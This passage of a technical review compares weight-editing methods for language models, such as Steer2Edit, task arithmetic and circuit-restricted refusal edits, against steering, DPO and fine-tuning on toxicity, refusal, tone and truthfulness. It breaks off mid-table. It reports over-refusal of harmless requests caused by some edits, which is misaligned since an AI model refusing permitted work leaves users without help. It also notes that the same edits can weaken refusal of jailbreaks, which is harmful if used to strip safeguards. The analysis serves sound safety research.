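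The push therefore depends on what the model was about to write, whereas ROSI's depends on an average with no particular connection to the safety direction. But amplification also enlarges negative components, so −3 becomes −6.6. The edit makes text more poetic only where the matrices already write at least slightly in the poetic direction. Xu and Sheng don't measure how often this happens on ordinary prompts. They do report a related limit. Their edits could bring out general styles but not a detailed persona, such as a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids.

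### The style edit against DPO

In one of the few direct tests of a weight edit against DPO on tone, Xu and Sheng compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained a separate DPO model for each style on 10,000 preference examples written by GPT-4. The scores below are averages over eight styles, and GPT-4 judged the outputs on both measures.

| Method | Style adherence | Answer quality (1–10) |
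|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 7.89 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 7.62 |
| DPO | 0.82 | 7.71 |
| Style edit | 0.95 | 7.13 |

The edit beat DPO by 13 percentage points at producing the requested style, but its answers scored 0.58 points lower for quality. With 320 test prompts for each style, the difference in style is far too large to be chance. Xu and Sheng's explanation is that DPO teaches a model to use a style selectively and fall back on neutral wording in unfamiliar situations, while the edit applies the style everywhere. They acknowledge that the edited answers sometimes lose subtlety or coherence.

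That explanation is plausible, but the difference could equally come from how strongly each method was applied. More training, or a smaller $\beta$, might have raised DPO's adherence and lowered its quality. Xu and Sheng searched for the best edit strength for each style but don't describe a similar search for DPO. Without a curve of adherence against quality for each method, we can't rule out that the two results are different compromises between those goals.

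The average also covers more than tone. The eight styles are happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap, so two are languages and only two are emotions. Only the poetic style has separate results. On that style, the edit's lead in adherence shrinks to 0.92 against 0.89, a difference that could be chance, and DPO's quality score is well above the edit's, at 7.93 against 7.17.

Some of the scores are also hard to explain. The unedited model scored exactly zero for adherence, although the judge was lenient and an ordinary chatbot's answers should occasionally count as happy, concise or verbose. The fixed strength of 1.0 is only slightly below the tuned range, yet it gave poor answer quality and an adherence of just 0.45. A weaker edit should produce less of the style, but it should also do less damage, and the unedited model's answers scored well without any of the style.

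A plain system prompt beat the edit on both measures. Xu and Sheng argue for the edit because a prompt takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. They simulated long conversations in a window of 8,192 tokens, deleting the oldest text when the window filled up. This deleted the system prompt at about turn 36, and the model lost its pessimistic style, while the edited model kept the style in over 98% of replies. Repeating the prompt at every turn also preserved the style, but filled the window by turn 23. Developers could avoid the loss by keeping the system prompt and deleting the oldest conversation turns instead, in which case the edit's advantage would be the space it saves.

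After the edit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower on six of seven tests of general ability, and 3.4 points lower on the seventh, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Xu and Sheng's method can also combine several styles in one edit.

### A separate strength for each component

ROSI and the style edit use one strength throughout the model. *Steer2Edit* instead calculates a strength for each attention head and each MLP neuron, and leaves most of them unchanged. It starts with two steering directions per layer, one for the attention part and one for the MLP part. Each direction is the difference between that part's average outputs on two sets of answers.

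For refusal, one set contains refusals of harmful requests and the other contains helpful answers to harmless ones. Unlike the data behind Model Surgery's refusal probe, these examples include harmless requests. However, the harmful requests are always refused and the harmless ones always answered, so the direction may mix signs of a dangerous topic with those of refusing.

Let $W$ be a head's output matrix or a single neuron's column in the down matrix, and let $\hat{v}$ be the steering direction for that layer and part, scaled to length 1. The change is

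$$\Delta W = \lambda\,\hat{v}\hat{k}^\top, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{W^\top\hat{v}}{\lVert W^\top\hat{v}\rVert}.$$

The output direction $\hat{v}$ makes the edit move the output only along the behaviour's direction. The input direction $\hat{k}$ determines which inputs trigger the edit. *Steer2Edit* proves that this choice of $\hat{k}$ gives the highest possible correlation between the change and the component's existing contribution along $\hat{v}$, so the edit acts most on inputs the component already responds to.

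Substituting $\hat{k}$ into the first formula gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^\top\hat{v}\rVert}\,\hat{v}\hat{v}^\top W,$$

which has the same form as the style edit. The edit multiplies each component's contribution along $\hat{v}$ by $1 + \lambda/\lVert W^\top\hat{v}\rVert$, and what is new is the rule for $\lambda$. It begins with an importance score $g$, the cosine similarity between $\hat{v}$ and the component's output for its average input. A positive score means that the component usually supports the behaviour, and a negative score means that it usually opposes it. The rule is then

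$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\eta,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\eta)}.$$

The setting $\rho$ limits the overall size of the edit, and $\eta$ (called $\alpha$ in the paper), between 0 and 1, controls how many components the edit leaves unchanged. Components whose scores lie within $\rho\eta$ of zero stay unchanged. For the others, the edit grows with the score's distance beyond that threshold, so statisticians call it a soft threshold.

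In a hypothetical example with three attention heads, $\rho = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.8$, which are within the range that the paper searched for LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The threshold is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the denominator is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. We assume that $\lVert W^\top\hat{v}\rVert$ is 2 for every head.

| Head | Score $g$ | Excess over 0.16 | $\lambda$ | Contribution along $\hat{v}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
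| A | 0.30 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 0.60 → 1.65 |
| B | 0.10 | none | 0 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.04 | −1.0 | −0.40 → −0.20 |

The edit strengthens head A, which supports refusal. It leaves head B unchanged and halves the opposition from head C. The rule can also turn an opposing component into a supporting one. If $\lVert W^\top\hat{v}\rVert$ were 0.5 for head C, the multiplier would be 1 − 2 = −1, and the head's contribution would change from −0.40 to 0.40.

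Tests on LLaMA2-7B-Chat show how much each part of the formula matters. Jailbreak refusal is the average over two kinds of attack, and accuracy is the average over tests of arithmetic, programming and common sense.

| Version | Jailbreak refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Full edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Average activation as the input direction | 87.9% | 21.8% |
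| Hard cut-off instead of the soft threshold | 41.3% | 18.6% |
| Raw dot product instead of cosine similarity | 15.4% | 4.5% |
| No threshold, so nearly every component changes | 0.1% | 6.3% |

Using the input direction hardly affects refusal but keeps accuracy about six points higher, which fits its purpose of limiting the edit to relevant inputs. Cosine similarity matters because outputs vary greatly in size between layers, and with a raw dot product the layers with the largest outputs dominate. Changing nearly every component broke the model, and its 0.1% refusal rate reflects that damage more than a tendency to comply.

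For refusal, the full edit mainly changed a few attention heads in later layers and almost no MLP neurons. This suggests that Model Surgery, which alters only the MLPs, may miss some of the components that matter most for refusal. The same calculation can also weaken refusal, as *Steer2Edit* acknowledges.

### Gains over activation steering

Compared with the strongest activation-steering baseline at matched accuracy on unrelated tasks, *Steer2Edit* reports average gains of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. These figures don't compare the edit with DPO or fine-tuning.

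The edits lowered accuracy by very different amounts. LLaMA2-70B-Chat's jailbreak refusal rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but its average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 35.7%. The steering setting with the highest refusal rate reached 79.4% with an accuracy of 37.9%, so the edit was clearly better for a developer willing to lose that much accuracy. A gentler steering setting reached 78.9% with an accuracy of 48.1%, and many developers would probably prefer it. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the edit raised refusal from 73.9% to 98.2%, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%. The search for settings ranked candidates by the target behaviour, which may explain why some of the chosen edits lowered accuracy so much.

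The edit also did better than steering in the OR-Bench test of over-refusal, though both made LLaMA2-7B-Chat refuse more harmless requests. Part of the edit's advantage may come from choosing components, which steering can also do. AUSteer, a method that scales selected activations while the model runs, reached 77.2% refusal and 30.2% accuracy on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, while the weight edit reached 88.2% refusal and 28.0% accuracy. The gap between the edit and AUSteer is much smaller than the gap between the edit and steering that shifts whole layers. *Steer2Edit* notes that each method selected its own components, so the test doesn't separate the effect of editing weights from that of better selection.

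For truthfulness, the edit raised the share of TruthfulQA questions on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct preferred the true answer from 40.3% to 53.1%, but lowered accuracy on other tasks from 65.8% to 62.7%. A language model had labelled the examples used to compute the direction. When a different model relabelled them, truthfulness still improved, to 50.6%, and accuracy on other tasks was 66.3%.

The test on reasoning length used models that write out long chains of thought before answering. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the edit cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average reasoning from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. The paper describes accuracy as comparable, but one of its ablations casts doubt on this for hard problems. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accuracy was 67.5% with 8,780 tokens for a version with a different input direction, but 44.4% with 5,299 tokens for the main edit, so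 the main edit evidently removes some useful reasoning.

### The comparison with training

*Steer2Edit* also compares its edit with full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA, and reports the results as charts. Full fine-tuning made models refuse more jailbreak prompts but often lowered accuracy sharply, especially on Mistral-7B. It improved truthfulness slightly but noticeably worsened other performance, and it was about as effective as steering at shortening reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA had almost no effect on refusal, truthfulness or reasoning length.

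The trained baselines imitated only the positive examples, which for safety were refusals of harmful requests, while the edit also used the negative examples, including helpful answers to harmless requests. Training only on refusals does nothing to keep a model answering ordinary questions, and the paper attributes the loss of accuracy to over-refusal. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of weight edits for refusing chosen categories of harm, found the same problem when it fine-tuned models on refusals alone. The models refused nearly all harmful requests but largely stopped distinguishing them from harmless ones. Supervised fine-tuning on both sets of examples would have been a fairer baseline.

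Limited capacity can't explain rank-1 LoRA's weak results, although the paper attributes them to it. Within one layer, every edited neuron receives a multiple of the same direction $\hat{v}$, so the combined change to the down matrix has rank one. The same is true of the heads in an attention output matrix. The LoRA baseline could change both matrices in every layer, so it could have represented the finished edit exactly. Training didn't produce that change, perhaps because of the examples, the learning rate or the number of steps.

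*Steer2Edit* did not test DPO, which would need different data because it compares answers to the same request, while the paper's refusals and helpful answers respond to different requests. A researcher could train the model directly to distinguish harmful from harmless requests by adding the opposite kind of answer to each one, then marking refusals as preferred for harmful requests and helpful answers as preferred for harmless ones. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, who rescale individual weights rather than make a rank-one edit, left fine-tuning out of their honesty tests because it needs labelled replies and gradients, which they say puts it in a different "cost class". That is a fair reason to report data and computing requirements separately, but a developer with the resources to train a model still needs to know which method works better.

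AlphaEdit, a weight edit designed to correct single facts, was also a weak baseline. It calculates a change that barely affects the model's response to a set of harmless inputs. Adapted to refusal, it raised LLaMA2-7B-Chat's jailbreak refusal only from 49.9% to 50.3%, and it had no useful effect on truthfulness. *Steer2Edit* concludes that protecting harmless inputs this way is too restrictive for changing behaviour. But the edit's location alone could explain the failure. The adapted version edited the MLP of a single layer, a third of the way through the model, while the successful refusal edit worked mainly through later attention heads. ROSI also achieved little when it changed only one layer.

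In *SWEET*, outside researchers Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted *Steer2Edit* to make reasoning models ignore irrelevant details in mathematics problems. On a model with eight billion weights, it raised accuracy on problems with such details from 46.1% to 56.4%, while activation steering reached 52.7%. On a 32-billion-weight model, *Steer2Edit* reached 71.0% and steering reached 70.5%. The researchers' own edit, which removes directions from selected heads and neurons, did better than both methods on both models, at 61.5% and 75.7%.

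## Can fine-tuned weight differences be added and subtracted to change behaviour?

The edits described so far calculate a weight change from a model's activations, whereas task arithmetic gets the change from fine-tuning. A developer trains a copy of a model on one kind of text, subtracts the original weights from the new ones, and adds or subtracts a multiple of the difference. This can lower toxicity and strengthen refusal, although most of the tests compare it with other edits rather than with DPO.

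### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the difference between the two sets of weights a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the full list of weights before fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the list afterwards, and $\lambda$ is the edit strength, which the researchers choose using validation data. The model that receives the edit, $\theta$, must have the same architecture.

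Suppose a model has only three weights, (0.50, −0.20, 0.10), and fine-tuning on abusive comments changes them to (0.60, −0.25, 0.10). The task vector is the difference, (0.10, −0.05, 0). Adding it to the original weights with $\lambda = 1$ gives the abusive model, and subtracting it from them gives (0.40, −0.15, 0.10). If a second task vector for concise answers is (0, 0.10, 0.05), adding it to the subtracted result gives (0.40, −0.05, 0.15).

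The arithmetic takes almost no computation, and a developer can try many strengths without retraining. But someone has to fine-tune the model first, so these methods lie between direct edits and LoRA. If the fine-tuning used LoRA, the task vector is the trained correction $BA$, and $\lambda$ scales it.

Subtracting a weight difference isn't guaranteed to reverse its effect, because a model's output is not a linear function of its weights. If adding the difference makes the model more abusive, subtracting it may not make the model more civil. The method relies on fine-tuning changing the weights so little that behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the weight change.

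### Subtracting toxicity from GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned the model on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. They used Detoxify to score 1,000 texts from each model for toxicity.

| Version | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
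| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10 billion |

The number of toxic texts fell from 48 to 8, a drop far too large to be chance, and perplexity rose by only 0.5. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change mattered. Subtraction also produced fewer toxic texts than fine-tuning on civil comments (8 against 18), though that difference is only just statistically significant.

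The last row shows gradient ascent, a cruder alternative that trains the model to assign low probability to toxic comments. It destroyed the model's ability to write. None of the resulting texts reached Detoxify's threshold for toxicity, but their average score was still 0.45, so the count of zero depended on where the threshold was set.

Ilharco and colleagues also combined addition and subtraction to build a task vector for judging whether Yelp reviews were positive, without using labelled Yelp reviews. They took a vector for the same task on Amazon reviews, added a vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one from training on unlabelled Amazon text. On T5-base, a small text model from Google, accuracy rose from 92.3% with Amazon training alone to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% with fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. The gain is small, but it suggests that part of a weight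 difference can represent a subject and another part a skill.

The toxicity result was an early demonstration on a weak model. Only one in twenty of the original model's texts was toxic, and the control test measured only perplexity. On LLaMA2-7B, subtracting a toxic task vector has been less clean. It lowered the ToxiGen score only from 79.1 to 73.1, while accuracy on BBH, the set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 39.0 to 30.1. (On tone, a task vector came close to Model Surgery in the test by Wang and colleagues.)

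### Separating the shared part from the toxic part

Fine-tuning a model on abusive text also changes how it handles grammar, informal English and short comments, and subtracting the whole task vector undoes some of those changes too. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) tried to subtract only what is specific to toxicity. They compared the toxic vector with task vectors from unrelated fine-tuning and left out of the subtraction anything the vectors shared.

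For each weight matrix, the procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each task vector, $W_i = U_i\Sigma_iV_i^\top$. The columns of $U_i$ are the output directions that fine-tuning changed.
2. Form the projection $P_i = U_iU_i^\top$, which keeps whatever lies along those directions and removes the rest.
3. Multiply the projections together. A direction that all the vectors use passes through almost unchanged, so it has an eigenvalue near 1. A direction that only one vector uses has an eigenvalue near 0.
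4. Put the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.85 into a matrix $Z$, and split each task vector into a shared part $ZZ^\top W_i$ and a unique part $W_i - ZZ^\top W_i$.

For two task vectors, each eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between a direction in one and the closest matching direction in the other. Directions 20° apart have an eigenvalue of 0.88 and count as shared, but directions 25° apart have an eigenvalue of 0.82 and do not.

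For example, toxic fine-tuning might change a layer's output along one direction for insults and another for sentence structure, while fine-tuning on physics problems might change it along the same sentence-structure direction and a third direction for equations. The method would class the sentence-structure direction as shared and subtract only the insult direction. This should harm general ability less because the edit preserves directions that are also used for other kinds of text.

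The definition has two weaknesses. First, the projection formula doesn't limit how many singular vectors are kept. Full fine-tuning usually changes a matrix at least slightly in every output direction, so the projection would remove nothing and everything in the toxic vector would count as shared. In practice the method presumably has to discard the weaker directions, and the result will depend on how many it discards. Second, a projection ignores sign. Safety training may push a model away from insults along the same direction in which toxic training pushes it towards them, and the method would class that direction as shared and protect it.

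Damirchi and colleagues used a rank-256 variant of LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA2-7B on toxic text from ToxiGen and, separately, from RealToxicityPrompts. The comparison vectors came from public versions of LLaMA2-7B trained on subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire, as well as on general instructions. The paper gives the number of these models as seven in the main text but lists ten in the appendix.

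| Method | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 17.3 | 73.1 | 31.5 |
| Model Surgery | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Unique part subtracted | 5.90 | 32.1 | 34.2 and 34.7 |

The last row has two ability scores because the two toxic vectors produced two edited models, but it has only one score on each toxicity test. Apparently each model was scored only on the test that matched its training data. If so, the table doesn't show that either model does well on both tests.

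Subtracting the unique part gave the lowest ToxiGen score, 7.8 points below Model Surgery, with about the same mean ability. However, MMLU accuracy fell by about two points in both edited models, whereas Model Surgery left it unchanged. Damirchi and colleagues report 47% less toxicity, but the ToxiGen score fell from 79.1 to 32.1, which is 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original score. Their method probably had an advantage on ToxiGen because its toxic vectors came from the same two collections as the tests, whereas Model Surgery's probe was trained on Jigsaw comments.

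It is unclear where the whole task vector's scores come from. According to the main text, the baseline scores come from the Model Surgery paper by Wang and colleagues, but the table's caption marks only three baselines as taken from there, and the whole task vector isn't one of them. If its scores do come from that paper, the two task-vector rows probably differ in training data as well as decomposition, and the improvement over the whole task vector can't be credited to decomposition alone. Damirchi and colleagues also leave out the Model Surgery paper's DPO result.

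Damirchi and colleagues provide better evidence for the decomposition with a test that changed only the set of comparison vectors. With more vectors, accuracy on other tasks fell more slowly as the edit became stronger. The trade-off was worst with just two vectors, from Meta's chat model and an uncensored version of it, and best with all of them. The eigenvalue threshold also mattered. When it was too high, the edit treated shared directions as unique, and accuracy fell sharply at high strengths. At 0.80, the edit protected too much and left more toxicity in place.

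### Fine-tuning towards opposite behaviours

Another way to remove the unwanted part of a task vector is to train two copies of the model towards opposite behaviours and use the difference between them. Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger introduced this method, contrastive weight steering, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). If $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta^+$ the copy trained towards a behaviour and $\theta^-$ the copy trained against it, the edited model is

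$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta^+ - \theta^-).$$

Anything both copies learn should cancel when one set of weight changes is subtracted from the other. Suppose the first of two weights affects flattery and the second affects answer length. Training towards flattery changes them by (0.1, 0.3), and training against it changes them by (−0.1, 0.3). The second weight changes equally because the example answers are equally long in both sets. The difference is (0.2, 0), so the edit changes flattery but not length. The matched pairs in ProFS cancel subject matter in much the same way, but in activations rather than weights.

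Fierro and Roger generated training answers by asking a model simple questions, using a system prompt to instruct it to show either a trait or its opposite. They then trained one copy of the model with LoRA on each set of answers, without the system prompt. The traits included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and malice. The main baselines were activation steering and ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that showed the trait.

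The weight edits generalised better than activation steering. On sycophancy tests that differed from the training questions, the weight edits changed the content of answers, while activation steering had a weak effect, especially on anything beyond tone. For malice, activation steering generalised less well to multiple-choice questions about ethics and produced more answers that contradicted the reasoning the model had just written.

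The refusal test started with a model that had learned in training never to refuse school mathematics questions. Fierro and Roger built their edit from a narrow set of obviously harmful questions, then tested the model on harmful questions worded like school mathematics. The weight edit made the model refuse these questions, while activation steering built from the same refusal data did not. But mixing some refusals into the original training also generalised surprisingly far, so a developer who controls the training data may not need the edit.

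These comparisons used only one form of activation steering. The only checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests, which give little evidence of how much the edits reduce general ability.

### Refusing chosen categories of request

Contrastive weight steering normally changes every layer. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) confined the changes to a circuit, a small set of components that strongly affect the behaviour. They made separate edits for crime, hate speech, health advice, legal advice and sexual content.

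To find the circuit, they ran the model twice on each request, once followed by the opening words of a refusal and once followed by the opening words of a compliant answer. They then used gradients to estimate how much the model's next-token probabilities would change if part of the first run took its values from the second, so they didn't have to test every component separately. They averaged these estimates over many requests to score each MLP output component and kept the top 15% or 20% of components, which make up less than 5% of the model's weights.

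Next, they fine-tuned two copies of the model on 700 requests from the chosen category, one to begin with a refusal and the other to begin by agreeing. They blocked changes outside the circuit, so the copies differed only in the selected weights. For each model and category, they applied this difference at the strength that gave the most refusals while keeping over-refusal below 10%, or 15% for health and legal advice.

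The next table shows results for Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT. The first number in each cell is the refusal rate in the target category. The second is over-refusal, measured on the same 500 harmless instructions for every category.

| Category | Unedited | Unrestricted, strength 1.0 | Unrestricted, strength 1.5 | Circuit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 34.8% / 0.4% | 83.6% / 2.2% | 96.0% / 7.8% | 90.8% / 2.8% |
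| Hate speech | 64.6% / 0.4% | 86.4% / 1.0% | 92.4% / 1.4% | 91.0% / 1.2% |
| Health advice | 4.6% / 0.4% | 47.2% / 4.2% | 89.0% / 40.2% | 52.2% / 9.6% |
| Legal advice | 1.0% / 0.4% | 23.8% / 3.2% | 81.8% / 34.4% | 36.8% / 11.2% |
| Sexual content | 8.0% / 0.4% | 83.0% / 3.6% | 99.0% / 32.2% | 74.2% / 3.2% |

When the strength of the unrestricted health edit rose from 1.0 to 1.5, over-refusal jumped from 4.2% to 40.2%. Kasliwal and colleagues call this a cliff and argue that no setting of the unrestricted edit matches their circuit edit in the health, legal and sexual categories. However, they tested no strength between 1.0 and 1.5, so a setting such as 1.1 might have matched it. Their direct comparison uses the unrestricted edit at 1.5, where the two edits have very different trade-offs. The model refuses 89.0% of health requests with the unrestricted edit and 52.2% with the circuit edit.

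At strength 1.0, the methods were much closer. The circuit edit was better on crime and hate speech. On health, its refusal rate was 5.0 points higher for target requests and 5.4 points higher for harmless ones. On sexual content, the unrestricted edit's refusal rate was 8.8 points higher for target requests, with almost the same over-refusal. Restricting the edit to a circuit therefore has a modest advantage on this model, and it varies by category.

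The printed example of a health request is "Write three words on feeling unwell today", and the legal example asks for three terms that define a court verdict. Neither is dangerous, which explains why the unedited model almost always answers requests in these two categories. Here, the edit teaches a model to avoid a subject that its operator has ruled out. None of the harmless instructions was chosen to resemble health or legal questions, so the test can't measure how precisely the model learned the limits of each subject.

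### Does the choice of circuit matter?

Kasliwal and colleagues compared their circuit edit with one that could change all the MLP output matrices. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the wider edit refused 86.0% of crime requests with 15.4% over-refusal, while the circuit edit refused 83.6% with 2.6% over-refusal. They attribute the gap to the choice of circuit. But the edits were also trained differently. The wider one used LoRA, about 4,000 examples and 25 passes through the data, while the circuit edit used 700 examples and eight passes. Any of these differences might have affected over-refusal.

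A second test kept the training the same but edited the lowest-scoring components instead of the highest-scoring ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, editing the high-scoring components gave refusal rates about 20 points higher on average. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, the gap was 11 points for crime and 4 for hate speech and sexual content. For health, editing the low-scoring components produced more refusals (62.6% against 52.2%) but also raised over-refusal to 26.4%. Both edits used the same strength. Since the low-scoring edit caused very little over-refusal on Llama, at most 1.8%, a higher strength might have closed part of the gap there.

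Across all six models and five categories, the circuit edits produced refusal rates from 14.2% to 92.8%. Over-refusal ranged from 0.6% to 15.8%, although the paper's text gives the highest as 12.8%. Standard activation steering was much less selective, with over-refusal from 22.2% to 68.0%. Each result comes from one training run, so small differences between the weight edits may not appear again if training is repeated.

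The edits also affected refusals outside their target categories. After the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 95.2% of prompts on SORRY-Bench, a collection covering 44 kinds of unsafe request, up from 75.0%. Its refusals of hate-related prompts rose from 76.2% to 95.0%. The circuits for any two categories shared more than half of their components, which may explain why the edits affected other categories. Wider refusal is useful to developers who want more caution about every kind of harm, but not to those who want to block a single subject.

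The two models tested most fully kept most of their general knowledge and arithmetic ability. MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original and GSM8K scores within 2.5. The ability to follow detailed instructions declined more. On IFEval, which tests whether a model meets requirements such as word limits, the sexual-content edit lowered Llama's score from 73.9% to 65.4%.

### The trained baseline

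Kasliwal and colleagues also trained rank-32 LoRA models on refusals alone, using about 700 examples per category. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, over-refusal ranged from 18.6% to 99.2%. For health advice on Gemma-3-4B-IT, the LoRA model refused 99.4% of the target requests and 83.4% of the harmless instructions.

They treat this as LoRA's only possible result because the trained model has no strength setting. But task arithmetic provides one, because the LoRA correction is itself a task vector and a developer could add half or a quarter of it to the original weights. That would give a trade-off curve to compare with the circuit edit, without further training. The paper has no DPO baseline.

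## What happens when several edits go into one model?

A developer may want a chatbot that avoids insults, refuses dangerous requests and answers warmly, which takes at least three edits to the same model. Almost all the results so far come from models with one edit. The few tests of combinations show that two edits can work together with moderate side effects, but longer sequences often fail. None of these tests combines edits for toxicity, refusal and tone.

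### Why edits interfere

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the directions for two properties, each scaled to length 1, and let $c = r_1 \cdot r_2$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that, for some input, one edit adds $m_1 r_1$ to a layer's output and another adds $m_2 r_2$. The output then moves along the two directions by

$$\Delta_1 = m_1 + c\,m_2, \qquad \Delta_2 = m_2 + c\,m_1.$$

Each edit therefore also shifts the property the other edit targets, in proportion to the overlap $c$. If the two directions are perpendicular, $c$ is zero and the edits don't interfere. The formula covers ROSI and the style edit, which both add a multiple of a fixed direction, although the sizes $m_1$ and $m_2$ vary with the input.

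*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between five conversational tones in layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. The cosine was −0.45 between concise and expert, and +0.46 between casual and empathetic. The next table applies the formula to these cosines.

| Pair of tones | Cosine | Movement in each tone if both edits push by 1 | Movement in the second tone if only the first edit is made | Push needed in each to move both by 1 |
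|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 1.82 |
| Casual and empathetic | +0.46 | 1.46 | +0.46 | 0.68 |
| Two perpendicular tones | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

When combined, edits for concise and expert replies cancel nearly half of each other's effect. Edits for casual and empathetic replies overshoot when combined, because the casual edit also adds some empathy. To move the casual tone by 1 and leave empathy unchanged, a developer would have to push by 1.27 along the casual direction and −0.58 along the empathetic one.

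If directions aren't scaled to the same length, a longer one can also reverse the effect of a shorter one. In Ghasemi and colleagues' study of personality traits, the steering vectors differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7. Adding two vectors with lengths of 2.8 and 1 and a cosine of −0.45 would move the second property by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26, the opposite of the intended direction.

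### Adding edits or applying them in sequence

A developer can compute two edits from the original model and add both, or make one edit and apply the second to the result. The two procedures give different models when the edits amplify a matrix's existing output. Suppose that output has a component of 3 along each of two directions, and each edit has a strength of 1.2. Either edit alone would raise the component along its direction to 6.6.

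| Cosine | Edits added together | In sequence, first property | In sequence, second property |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 4.98 for both | 5.85 | 3.04 |
| +0.46 | 8.26 for both | 9.17 | 10.24 |

In the sequence with opposed directions, the first edit reduces the second component from 3 to 1.38, so the second edit has less to amplify. When the directions agree, the first edit enlarges the second component and the second edit amplifies it further.

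Edits that remove directions have a similar problem. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.46, subtracting both projections at once turns an output of 1 along the first direction into −0.46 along the second. Applying the projections in sequence removes the second direction completely but can leave some of the first. Using a single projection to remove the whole plane containing both directions avoids both errors.

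A developer who applies the edits one after another can also remeasure the second direction on the edited model. The first edit changes the activations, so a direction measured earlier may no longer separate the two kinds of text as well. But the new direction may not be perpendicular to the first, so the second edit can still undo part of the first.

### A detoxified model made more negative

Wang and colleagues made two Model Surgery edits to LLaMA2-7B, one after the other. They detoxified the model, trained a new probe for negative emotion on the detoxified version, and then made the second edit.

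| Version | Negative replies | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Mean ability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 63.7% | 51.4 | 79.1 | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Detoxified | 65.3% | 5.17 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 6.53 |
| Negative tone only | 77.6% | not reported | not reported | 32.4 | 6.91 |
| Detoxified, then negative tone | 74.2% | 5.42 | 37.4 | 33.2 | 7.14 |

The second edit barely changed toxicity. The RealToxicityPrompts score rose by 0.25 points, which is well within chance variation, and the ToxiGen score fell slightly. This is a fairly demanding test, since gloomy text could easily have become insulting.

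The tone edit raised negative replies by only 8.9 points in the detoxified model, compared with 13.9 points in the original. Ability also fell less than the two separate losses would suggest. Detoxification alone lowered the ability score by 1.0 point and the tone edit alone lowered it by 3.5. Together those losses would leave a score of 31.4, but the combined model scored 33.2. Both differences could have the same cause, because an edit that changes behaviour less would probably also reduce ability less.

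Wang and colleagues tested only this pair, in this order. They didn't try adding the two original edits together. They also didn't test the second edit with the probe from the unedited model, so it's unclear whether training a new probe helped. They left out refusal, which they had edited only in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B. They didn't train a DPO or LoRA model for the same pair of properties either, so it's unclear whether training would combine them better.

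### Mixed styles and safety

Xu and Sheng combine styles in a third way. They add the directions first and then build one edit from the sum:

$$\hat{r}_{\text{composite}} = \lambda_1\hat{r}_1 + \lambda_2\hat{r}_2,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each style. With equal weights, the edit responds to the sum of the two components in a matrix's output. If the output has a component of +3 along the poetic direction and −3 along the pessimistic one, the sum is zero and the edit does nothing. Two separate edits would have enlarged both components, including the negative one.

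The overlap also affects the strength of the combined edit. The published formula doesn't rescale the sum to length 1, and the size of the weight change depends on the square of the sum's length, which is $2 + 2c$ when both weights are 1. The squared length is 1.10 for a pair as opposed as concise and expert, and 2.92 for a pair as similar as casual and empathetic, so the same value of $\alpha$ would produce a much stronger edit for the second pair.

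Xu and Sheng tested two mixtures on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Version | Style adherence | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 7.89 |
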